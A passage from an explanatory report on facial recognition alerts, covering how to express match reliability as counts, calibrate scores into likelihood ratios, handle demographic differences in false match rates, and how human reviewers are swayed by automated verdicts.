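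Later work also found that people do better with counts than with probabilities, but scores were lower. In a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, an average of 4 percent of answers were correct with probabilities and 24 percent with counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) examined why most people still fail with counts. Weber and colleagues gave 180 students, most of them training to teach mathematics, one problem in each format and asked them to write down their calculations. In 49 percent of the problems set in counts, the students turned the counts back into probabilities. On one problem, about heroin addiction, 61 percent of those who kept to the counts were right, compared with 9 percent of those who converted them. The students chose their own method, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the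 students who chose each one. Still, the group with the stronger mathematical training converted about as often as the rest.

The general public does worse. *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* (Pighin, Filimon and Tentori, 2024) reports three online studies with 2,238 participants, all of whom received the information as counts. The first study tested 762 UK residents, more than half of whom had degrees, and 17.2 percent gave the right answer. The score was 17.4 percent when participants chose from a list of possible answers, and 14.3 percent in the third study.

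Counts may also help mainly people who are already good with numbers. Chapman and Liu, in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found this among 342 students. They also describe a study of prenatal screening in which obstetricians did better with counts, while midwives, pregnant women and their companions did equally badly with both formats. People also can't easily tell which format helps them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, participants reasoned consistently better with counts but rated the two formats as similarly useful, so asking guards which version they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

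All these experiments asked people to do a calculation, and none tested staff who check faces. A guard should not have to do one. Someone at head office can do it once and tell him that 36 of the last 86 alerts were right. The research gives good reason to prefer counts in training and in the manager's own calculations, and it makes a finished count a sensible choice for the guard. The studies did not examine whether being told "36 of 86" changes how carefully he looks at the next face.

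### Why a score of 90 is not a 90 percent chance

The 42 percent is an average over all the shop's alerts. An alert with a score far above the threshold is more likely to be right than one that only just reaches it, so it makes sense to use the score as well, although the score is not itself a probability.

Suppose a supplier's scores run from 0 to 1, and the next version of the software reports the square root of each one. A pair that used to score 0.81 now scores 0.90. If the supplier also takes the square root of the threshold, every decision stays the same. The evidence about the two faces hasn't changed either, so the higher score can't mean they are 9 percentage points more likely to belong to the same person.

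To turn a score into evidence, an analyst needs to know how often it occurs in *mated* pairs (two images of one person) and in *non-mated* pairs (images of two different people). Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = frequency of this score in mated pairs / frequency of this score in non-mated pairs

A likelihood ratio of 100 means that the score is 100 times as common when the faces belong to one person as when they belong to two. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the faces belong to different people, even if the software declares a match. In the bell curves drawn earlier from Hua and colleagues' test, a score at the threshold of 0.4 has a likelihood ratio of 0.38.

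Forensic scientists already use likelihood ratios to report the strength of evidence. *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023), a review of forensic face recognition, describes scales that replace the number with words such as "weak", "medium" and "strong", each covering a range of ratios. Converting face-matching scores into likelihood ratios is called *calibration*.

The likelihood ratio still leaves out the base rate. Bayes' rule puts it back, in a form that uses odds:

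odds after seeing the score = odds before × likelihood ratio

### One conversion, worked through

In an invented example, an algorithm produces scores with no upper limit. Non-mated pairs score 40 on average and mated pairs score 100, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 87.5 then gives an FMR of about one in a million and misses about 11 percent of listed people, much like the system in the shop.

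Because the two curves have the same width, most of the bell-curve formula cancels. What remains is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio (LR) for a score s:

ln LR = [(s − 40)² − (s − 100)²] / (2 × 10²)

For a score of 90, this is (2,500 − 100) / 200 = 12. The likelihood ratio is e¹², or about 163,000.

An alert matches the visitor to one particular person on the list. Four in 5,000 visitors are listed. If each of the 1,000 listed people is equally likely to come in, the chance that this visitor is that person was one in 1.25 million before the comparison. Multiplying these odds by 163,000 gives 0.13 to 1, or a probability of about 12 percent. Over ten days, about one right alert and seven or eight wrong ones would score close to 90.

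The chance that an alert is right depends on all 1,000 comparisons, because each could have produced a high score. Starting from the 4 in 5,000 wrongly gives 99 percent because it leaves out 999 of them.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the shop's alert is right |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 49,000 | 4% |
| 90 | 163,000 | 12% |
| 95 | 3.3 million | 72% |
| 100 | 66 million | 98% |

The false alerts cluster just above the threshold, while most of the right ones score well above it. At the passport gate, the odds were 999 to 1 in the traveller's favour before the comparison, and a score of 90 from the same algorithm would raise them to about 163 million to 1. The same score therefore corresponds to a different probability in each place, so no single probability printed on the software for a score of 90 could be correct in both.

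### What calibration needs and when it fails

The worked example assumed the two curves, but a real calibration requires measuring them on many mated and many non-mated pairs that resemble those the system will process. *3D Face Reconstruction* stresses the quality of both the new image and the stored one, which the camera, compression and resizing can all affect. Like a supplier's error rates, the curves apply only to similar cameras and people and to the same version of the algorithm.

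Bell curves make calibration convenient, and *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) starts from them in a calibration method for voices. But they can be wrong in the tails. In the example, the curve predicts that a non-mated pair will reach a score of 100 about once in a billion comparisons, so the ratio of 66 million depends on a part of the curve that hardly any test could observe. Relatives and lookalikes are likely to make such scores more common than the curve predicts.

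Suppose the supplier ran three million independent non-mated comparisons and none scored above 95. By the rule of three, the true rate of such scores could still be as high as one in a million. About 69 percent of mated pairs score above 95, so the data support a likelihood ratio of at least 690,000 for scores in that range. In the shop, this makes such an alert at least 36 percent likely to be right. The bell curves would put that chance at 97 percent. The difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, so a careful supplier would cap the ratios it reports at what its test can support.

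A score also reduces two images to one number, so a likelihood ratio calculated from it may differ from the ratio that all the information in the images would give. Because nobody knows the true ratio for real faces, *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) used simulated data, where it is known, to compare it with the output of score-based methods.

A shop can test the conversion without this mathematics. It can take all the alerts that the system gave around a 10 percent chance of being right and count how many were right. If 30 out of 100 were right, or only 1, the calibration does not fit that shop.

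## Allowing for error rates that differ between groups

The shop's false alert rate averages 0.1 percent, but it may differ greatly between groups of visitors. A *demographic differential* is a difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age, skin tone, race or region of birth. In 2019, NIST found such differences in most of the algorithms it tested. A guard who knows only the average will trust alerts about some groups more than he should.

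### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

False matches mostly happen between people who look alike, so they are most common between people of the same sex, similar age and shared ancestry. In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) found that a false match was roughly a tenth as likely between a man and a woman as between two people of the same sex.

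The rate also differs between groups, because an algorithm may give pairs of strangers in one group slightly higher scores than pairs in another. In the earlier invented example, pairs of strangers averaged 40 points, and a threshold of 87.5 gave a false match rate (FMR) of about one in a million. If one group averages 45, its FMR at the same threshold is about 11 in a million. False matches come from the far end of the score curve, where a small shift multiplies the rate, even though the two curves would look almost the same on a graph. A different threshold for each group could correct for this, but NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out that a system usually has no means of adjusting itself to the person in the photograph.

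*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes shifts of this kind in ArcFace, a widely used research algorithm. Among White, Black and Asian people alike, images of two different women tended to score higher than images of two different men, and two images of the same woman tended to score lower than two images of the same man. Women therefore tended to have more false matches and more false non-matches. In most of the studies the paper compares, Black Americans had more false matches at a fixed threshold and White Americans had more false non-matches.

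One likely cause of these differences is the photographs that developers use to train an algorithm. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics*, cite evidence that algorithms developed in Asia recognise Asian faces more easily and those developed in Europe recognise White faces more easily.

News reports have often blamed differences in error rates on dark skin itself. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes how Krishnapriya and colleagues tested this idea with police photographs of Black men. They chose pairs of photographs of different men, some with similarity scores high enough to cause false matches and others with average scores, and asked three people to rate the skin tone in each photograph. If darker skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have been rated darker, but the ratings hardly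 differed. A second experiment with corrected colours gave the same result. This is fair evidence against skin tone as the main cause of false matches, but the photographs were evenly lit and almost none showed light skin.

Lighting does affect false non-matches. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes a camera that underexposes dark skin or overexposes fair skin, and one that photographs very tall or short people at an angle because nobody adjusts it. Suppose the passport gate's 2 percent false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1 percent for half of the travellers and 3 percent for the other half. Out of 10,000 travellers, the gate would wrongly refuse 50 from the first half and 150 from the second. If the ten impostors were evenly split and the gate stopped them all, about one refusal in 11 would be correct in the first half and one in 31 in the second. Better lights and a camera that moves up and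 down could narrow this gap, but they may do little to reduce group differences in false matches, which occur even with good portraits.

### What NIST's tests show

The 2019 study tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million photographs, according to NIST. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* says the study found very small differences in error rates between groups among the most accurate algorithms, but large variation overall. Those algorithms are now old, and some developers have since reduced the differences.

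NIST's current one-to-many test searches for 654,000 people in a list of about 350,000. It divides them into eight groups by sex and four regions of birth (East Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia). For each algorithm, NIST sets the threshold so that East European women have a false alert rate of 0.2 percent, and measures the other groups at that threshold. In one example from NIST's guide to the results, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, which would be about 40 percent of searches. The list held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, so its make-up explains only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

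Age can matter as much as region. The guide also shows one-to-one results for an algorithm from the supplier Innovatrics, with every comparison made between two people of the same sex, age band and country:

| People compared | FMR at the same threshold |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

An impostor using the passport of someone of the same sex, age and country is much more likely to pass the face match in some groups than in others.

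NIST has generally found that false match rates differ between groups much more than miss rates do, and that false match rates tend to be higher for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. It stresses that there are exceptions, so buyers need the results for the algorithm they are considering. For one-to-one algorithms, NIST publishes the lowest and highest false match rates among 50 groups defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes.

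Buyers may also see summary measures, which reduce all the groups' rates to one number. NIST describes two in its Interagency Report 8429, and the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 requires both. One divides the highest rate by the *geometric mean*, which for n groups is the nth root of the product of their rates. For two groups with false alert rates of 0.04 and 0.16 percent, the geometric mean is 0.08 percent and the result is 2. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and rises towards 1 as the rates become more unequal.

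These measures help a buyer compare algorithms but are little help in understanding what an alert means. Rates of 4 and 16 percent also give a result of 2, even though a system with those rates would be useless in a shop. If one group had no false matches in the test, the geometric mean would be zero and the first measure could not be calculated. A manager should therefore ask for each group's false match rate.

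### The UK police search algorithm

In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the algorithm that police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, and the software returns the most similar faces. The people at risk from a false match are those in the database, since one of them could become a suspect.

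The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and through agencies for actors and extras. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and White men and women. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

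Without a threshold, the correct face came first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The differences between groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold:

| Threshold | Correct person found | False alerts, all | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
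| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, the false alert rate was 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for White people. The last figure amounts to about one false alert in some 1,600 searches, so any ratio that uses it is very uncertain. The rate for Black women is based on 60 volunteers and could plausibly be from 5 to 15 percent. Even so, the difference between Black women and Black men is far too large to be due to chance.

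At a threshold of 0.90, the system made no false alerts, but it missed more people, and its miss rate differed between groups. It found 97.9 percent of the Asian volunteers, 91.3 percent of the White volunteers and 86.9 percent of the Black volunteers. A stricter threshold can therefore remove a difference between groups in false alerts but create a difference in how often the system misses people.

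Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later it reversed the decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

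Those two percentages are not enough to judge whether the higher threshold was a mistake, because they don't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. Some of those leads must have been false, and police are better off without them. Others were probably correct, because a suspect in a blurred CCTV picture may get a low score even against his own photograph.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that at the setting police use, the algorithm finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches if they are in the database. In the laboratory's test, the system reached 99 percent only at a threshold of about 0.80 or below, the range where the groups' false alert rates differ. If the police setting is in that range, the "limited set of circumstances"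 includes normal police use. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold was.

The tested software dates from 2020, and its supplier has updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a different algorithm, from Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, within a range of thresholds, the Idemia algorithm found everyone it should have and gave no false alerts for any group. That is a much better result, but a test of this size can't prove that the groups' rates are equal. If the test included about 60 Black women and 600 searches for them, as the earlier one did, the rule of three would only put their false alert rate below 0.5 percent.

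### How the watchlist changes who is falsely alerted

Because most false matches occur within a group, visitors who resemble many of the people on the list face more chances of a false match. Drozdowski and colleagues call this the *watchlist imbalance effect*. For a list with N₁ people from the visitor's own group and N₂ from another, the formula for the false alert rate becomes:

false alert rate = 1 − (1 − FMR within the group)^N₁ × (1 − FMR between the groups)^N₂

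Suppose the FMR is 4 in a million between two women, 1 in a million between two men, and 0.1 in a million between a man and a woman. With 1,000 people on the list, the results are:

| Make-up of the list | False alert rate for women | False alert rate for men |
|---|---|---|
| 900 women, 100 men | 0.36% | 0.02% |
| 500 women, 500 men | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 100 women, 900 men | 0.05% | 0.09% |

When the list is mostly men, men get more false alerts than women, even though the algorithm confuses women four times as often. Drozdowski and colleagues found the same reversal in an experiment with ArcFace and photographs of about 13,000 people. The formula somewhat overestimated the false alert rates but very closely predicted the ratio of men's rate to women's.

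A shop can make error rates differ between groups without changing its software. If it adds 300 young men to its watchlist after a series of thefts, innocent young men will trigger more false alerts. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, advised police forces to test routinely for bias from who is on the watchlist as well as from the technology. The same advice makes sense for shops.

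The number of false alerts in a group also depends on how many of its members the system scans. When the National Physical Laboratory assumed equal numbers of searches for each group at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the wrongly returned top candidates and White men 4 percent. When it matched the mix of searches to the people police arrest, Black women made up 9 percent and White men 29 percent. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect fairness more than the algorithm does. This is true of the totals, but changing the mix does not make the algorithm better at telling two Black women apart.

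The formula does not suit every system. Most one-to-many algorithms compare the visitor with each face separately, but NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* notes that some adjust their scores to keep the false alert rate the same as the list grows. This adjustment also reduces the differences in that rate between groups. A shop that uses such an algorithm has to measure its false alert rates directly.

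### What the difference does to the shop's alerts

Suppose that half of the shop's visitors belong to group A, with a false alert rate of 0.04 percent, and half to group B, with a rate of 0.16 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent. The visits by listed people are split equally, and the system misses 10 percent of them in each group. Over ten days:

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
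| Visits | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Right alerts | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| False alerts | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Alerts that are right | 64% | 31% | 42% |

The guard sees the same screen each time. If head office has told him that 42 percent of alerts are right, he will trust alerts too little for group A and too much for group B.

The percentages also depend on how many listed people each group contains. If 8 of the 40 visits by listed people came from group A and 32 from group B, 42 percent of alerts would be right in each group. An innocent visitor from group B would still be four times as likely to set off an alert as one from group A. A manager who checks only the share of alerts that are right could miss this difference, so she also needs to compare the false alert rates.

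### Choosing what to change and what to tell staff

The shop can change the threshold, what it tells the guard, or both. The table compares five choices, using the bell curves from the earlier scoring example, adjusted to fit the two groups.

| Choice | False alerts in ten days, A and B | Listed visits missed, of 40 | What the guard is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average rate | 10 and 40 | 4 | 42 in 100 alerts are right |
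| The worst group's rate | 10 and 40 | 4 | At least 31 in 100 are right |
| A threshold strict enough for group B | 2 and 10 | 7 | At least 62 in 100 are right |
| A separate threshold for each group | 25 and 25 | 4 | About 42 in 100 are right |
| Confidence adjusted to the apparent group | 10 and 40 | 4 | 64 in 100 for A, 31 in 100 for B |

An average is simple and keeps group membership out of the guard's decision, but it is wrong for both groups, and he will approach innocent people in group B too readily. Treating everyone alike does not necessarily protect the shop legally. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a uniform practice that puts one racial group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the business can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Police forces and other public authorities must also have due regard to equality in their work.

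Quoting the worst group's rate avoids overconfidence about either group. "At least 31 in 100" is true of both, and the guard doesn't need to guess anyone's race. But he may start to ignore alerts, including the ones about group A that are usually right. The worst rate is also hard to measure when there are many groups. If the shop divided its 86 alerts among 24 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity, most would have only three or four alerts, and the lowest percentage would be largely due to chance. The supplier's larger tests are a better source. Quoting the worst rate also doesn't reduce the 50 false alerts.

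A stricter threshold removes most false alerts. In the example, raising it from 87.5 to about 90.3 lowers group B's false alert rate to 0.04 percent and cuts the total from 50 to 12, but the system misses about three more visits by listed people. NIST recommends setting the threshold to limit false alerts in the group with the highest rate. The same threshold applies to everyone, and innocent people in both groups are falsely flagged less often. The fourfold gap remains because group A's rate falls too. With poor cameras, the system might miss far more listed people than in this example, as the police forces complained, and those misses might be unequal between groups.

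Separate thresholds can make the false alert rates equal. To bring both groups to 0.1 percent, the shop would lower group A's threshold and raise group B's. The system would then miss about 8 percent of listed visitors in group A and 12 percent in group B. One argument for this is that an innocent person's risk should not depend on how well an algorithm distinguishes faces like his. But the software would have to classify each visitor by group, and it would sometimes be wrong, especially about people of mixed ancestry. A customer who set off an alert only because the software used a lower threshold for his race could complain of direct race discrimination, which a business can't justify by pointing to a legitimate aim. An algorithm that adjusts its own scores to keep false alert rates steady may achieve some of the same benefit without racial labels.

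Adjusting the stated confidence to the visitor's apparent group seems the most accurate choice because it prompts the guard to be more careful about group B, where most alerts are wrong, but it requires the same guess about race. The calculation also depends on each group's share of listed visitors. If 36 of the 40 visits by listed people came from group B, the screen would show that 26 in 100 alerts are correct for group A and 45 in 100 for group B. The guard would then trust alerts about group B more, even though its innocent members get four times as many false alerts, because more listed people belong to it. He might also treat membership of group B as evidence against a customer, even without an alert. Treating customers differently because of race would also create the same legal problem as separate thresholds.

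The best place to start is with the stricter threshold and an algorithm whose error rates differ little between groups among people like the shop's customers. The shop can then give the guard one "at least" figure for all alerts. Managers should have the separate rates because they choose the supplier and threshold and need to monitor results by group. In training, guards can learn that false alerts are more common for some groups and that the right response is to check every alert carefully.

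### Why human review may not cancel the difference

The Home Office relies on trained officers to check each possible match, but the laboratory's test did not include those checks. People have a similar weakness to the algorithms. They recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races, which psychologists have long known as the *other-race effect*.

In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021), Dooley, Downing and colleagues tested 545 untrained people, roughly balanced by sex and skin type, on face matching. Some questions asked whether two photographs showed the same person, and others asked participants to find one person among nine faces of the same sex and skin type. Participants did better with faces like their own and, overall, with the faces of men and light-skinned people. Where the academic algorithms showed a bias, it was about as large as the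 human one. Commercial systems made too few errors for the researchers to measure any major difference between groups.

These participants did not see a machine's verdict, and the photographs were of celebrities, so the size of the effect may be different in a shop. Still, the result shows how human review could widen the difference between groups. Suppose a guard wrongly confirms 20 percent of the false alerts about group A and 30 percent of those about group B, whose faces he finds harder to tell apart. He would approach 2 innocent people from group A and 12 from group B, so a fourfold difference in false alerts would become a sixfold difference in innocent people approached. To make the numbers equal, he would have to wrongly confirm only 5 percent of the false alerts about group B.

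A warning about the differential might make a reviewer check alerts about group B more carefully. It might also lead him to dismiss correct ones, or to remember only that group B sets off more alerts. No published experiment appears to have measured what people who check face matches do after being told about demographic differentials. Researchers could randomly give reviewers an average rate, the worst group's rate, separate rates for each group or no rate, and then compare their sensitivity and criterion for each group's faces.

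## How a machine's verdict changes what staff decide

Staff usually know the software's verdict before they compare the faces, because the gate has stayed shut or the alert has sounded. To test the effect of this, psychologists have shown people pairs of faces with verdicts of "same" or "different", some of them wrong, and measured how the verdicts changed people's answers.

### When the verdict is wrong

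In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) asked students at the University of Kent to judge 210 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed two different people. Each pair carried a coloured label like those on a gate officer's screen: green for "same", red for "different" and yellow for "unresolved". The labels were right on 60 percent of pairs, wrong on 20 percent and unresolved on 20 percent. They did not come from software, and the researchers rotated them so that each pair appeared with a right label for some students and a wrong or unresolved one for others.

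One group of 30 students was told to ignore the labels. A second group of 30 was told to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table gives the share of pairs each group judged correctly.

| Instruction | Pair shows | Label right | Label unresolved | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
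| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The students who tried to ignore the labels still did 8 or 9 points worse when the label was wrong than when it was right. Among those who checked, the gap was about 20 points. When they looked at two different people, they did only one point better with a correct "different" label than with an unresolved one, but 21 points worse with a wrong "same" label. They also rejected many correct labels, including 30 percent of the correct "different" ones.

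A third group of 30 students saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they learned after each answer whether they had been right. This was meant to build trust, as a gate might by working well for weeks. In the last 70 pairs, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points for pairs of the same person and by 39 points for pairs of different people. The second figure is rough because it is based on only 30 answers, one from each student.

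### Whether people look less carefully

A wrong verdict could mislead a viewer in two ways. She might look less carefully at the faces, which would lower her sensitivity (d'). Or she might look just as carefully but need less resemblance to answer "same", which would shift her criterion (c).

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces to rate on a seven-point scale, from certainly the same person to certainly different people. One group saw no verdicts. The others saw each pair marked "same person" or "different people", and the booklet told one group that these verdicts came from a computer and another that they came from a human. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so they carried no information. The analysis left out 33 volunteers who had misjudged pairs of celebrities.

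| Verdict shown | Same-person pairs called "same" | Different-person pairs called "same" | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

A "same" verdict shifted people's criterion, making them readier to answer "same" whether or not the faces matched. The differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error, though a small loss is still possible. The volunteers also had as long as they liked, and an officer with a queue might well look less carefully after seeing a verdict.

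Verdicts from a human had almost the same effect as verdicts from a computer. Changing the verdict from "different" to "same" raised the share of different-person pairs that people wrongly called "same" by 8.3 percentage points when the verdict came from a human and 8.7 when it came from a computer. Yet 18 percent of those asked said they did not trust other people to identify someone, compared with 8 percent for computers. A shop that asks a second guard to confirm an alert may therefore gain little if the second guard already knows what the first one thinks.

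A shift in criterion helps when verdicts are mostly right, but not when they are no better than chance. If people respond to each verdict as in the table, their overall d' is 1.30 when half of the verdicts are wrong. When 95 percent are right, people call 71.7 percent of same-person pairs and 17.4 percent of different-person pairs "same", and d' rises to 1.51. The extra accuracy comes entirely from the verdicts, since people are no better at comparing faces than before.

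### Better than before, but worse than the machine

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, tested more realistic aids. In five online experiments, 608 people in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84. Half of the pairs showed the same person. For the second set, most participants saw "Computer says: same" or "Computer says: different" and were told to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

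| Aid | Aid alone | People alone | People with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 2 of 84 pairs | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| The same, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Wrong on 6 pairs | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong on 8 pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on 8 pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
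| Wrong on 38 pairs | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| The same, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Every accurate aid raised scores by about 7 to 10 points, while people without an aid did no better in the second half. But people who used an accurate aid would, on average, have scored higher by copying its answers.

In the first experiment, the average participant got about 14 of the 84 aided pairs wrong. The aid was wrong on only two, so at least 12 of those mistakes came from overruling a correct verdict. Participants therefore overruled about one in seven of the aid's correct verdicts, even though they knew it was right 97.6 percent of the time.

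The participants also failed to catch many of the aid's errors. On the pairs where it was wrong, they did 5 points worse than unaided people when the faces belonged to one person and 15 points worse when they belonged to two. These figures are imprecise because the experiment had only four such pairs. In the fifth experiment, one aid made errors that should have been obvious, on pairs that at least 89 percent of unaided people had judged correctly. Carragher and Hancock expected people to correct these errors and beat the aid, but accuracy on those pairs fell, and the participants' d' of 2.27 was below the aid's 2.62. Fysh and Bindemann cite reports of real gates also making obvious errors, such as accepting men as women.

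The aid that was wrong on nearly half of the pairs did not make people less accurate overall, even when they didn't know how inaccurate it was. People may be able to sense roughly how good an aid is while using it, as Carragher and Hancock suggest, but an unchanged average is weak evidence for this. If right and wrong verdicts sway people equally, and about half of the verdicts are right, the gains and losses cancel out. This happened in Howard and colleagues' experiment, where the verdicts clearly changed people's answers but left their overall accuracy at about 74 percent.

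### Both faults in the same person

Hua and colleagues showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of an aid that was right on 72 of the pairs, and gave a final answer. Collecting both answers makes it easier to see when people deferred to the aid. Accuracy rose from 65.3 percent on first answers to 78.9 percent on final answers, still well below the aid's 92.3 percent.

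An ideal user of this aid would have switched whenever her first answer was wrong and the aid was right, and never when it was the other way round. The published counts allow an estimate of what people did:

| | First answer wrong, aid right | First answer right, aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | About 3,060 | About 345 |
| Switched to the aid's verdict | 1,513 (about 49%) | 138 (about 40%) |

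People were only slightly more willing to change their answer to match the aid's when the aid was right than when it was wrong. About three-quarters of their final mistakes came from keeping a wrong answer despite a correct verdict from the aid, and the rest came from agreeing with a wrong verdict.

These totals could combine two types of people, some who follow every verdict and others who ignore the aid. Another experiment by the same group, which Hua and colleagues cite, suggests that many people do some of each. In it, 160 people judged 40 pairs with an aid that was wrong on two of them, and 37 people scored exactly 95 percent, the same as the aid. Eight of the 37 accepted every verdict, and another eight corrected both of the aid's errors but overruled two correct verdicts. The other 21 must have accepted one error, corrected the other and overruled one correct verdict, showing both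 automation bias and disuse.

### Doubt and time pressure

How sure people felt had a large effect on whether they switched to the aid's verdict. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment marked each answer as a guess, probable or definite. The last two columns show how often they switched, as a share of all their answers at each level of confidence.

| First answer | Correct | Switched when the aid was right | Switched when the aid was wrong |
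|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 57% | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 63% | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 74% | 7% | 7% |

People who felt certain seldom reconsidered when the aid disagreed, although they had good reason to. Their "definite" answers were wrong 26 percent of the time, while the aid was wrong only 8 percent of the time. Confident answers were more accurate than unsure ones, so deferring to the aid more often when unsure is reasonable.

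Time pressure made the first answers worse, which left the aid more to correct:

| Time to view the faces | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

People changed their answers more often when they had only 2 seconds, mainly because more of their first answers were wrong. The number of changes equaled 48, 49 and 46 percent of the number of wrong first answers in the three conditions, so hurried people were hardly more likely to change their answer in a given disagreement.

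Hua and colleagues had expected hurried people to accept more of the aid's errors. On the pairs where the aid was wrong, seeing its verdict cut the number of correct answers by 44 percent when people had 2 seconds, 45 percent when they had 5 seconds and 31 percent when they had 10 seconds. The difference was not statistically significant, and each condition had only two such pairs, though the smaller drop at 10 seconds is consistent with an effect of time pressure. An earlier version with an easier test also showed the expected pattern, but that result was not significant either.

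Another limit of the design is that the faces were no longer visible when the verdict appeared, so participants could decide whether to defer to it but couldn't look again. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a second look would help an officer at a gate, who can take one.

Other things that make faces harder to compare may also increase reliance on the software. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment in which people shifted their confidence further towards the algorithm's verdict when surgical masks covered part of the faces.

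### What trust does

In the experiment with the 95 percent accurate aid, the 160 participants said beforehand whether they trusted it to help them, and only 30 said no. On average, participants got 82.2 percent of pairs right alone and 91.3 percent with the aid. The typical gain was 10 points among those who trusted it and about 6 points among those who did not.

People who trusted the aid were also more likely to accept its errors. Without a verdict, both groups correctly judged about 78 percent of the difficult pairs chosen for the aid's errors. When the aid gave the wrong verdict, this fell to 53 percent among those who trusted it and 67 percent among those who did not. The group that did not trust the aid was small, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. They also did not assign people to trust or distrust the aid, so another difference between the groups may explain part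 of the result.

Whether someone relies on a machine depends on how much they trust it compared with their own ability. Participants rated their trust in the machine and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10. The more their trust exceeded their confidence, the more they tended to gain from the aid. But their confidence barely predicted how well they could match faces. An officer who relies on her own judgement because she thinks she has "a good eye" may be no better at matching faces than a colleague who defers to the gate.

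Some people changed their minds about the aid after using it. Of the 30 who did not trust it at first, 14 said afterwards that it had helped them. Only 6 of the 130 who trusted it at first said that it had not helped.

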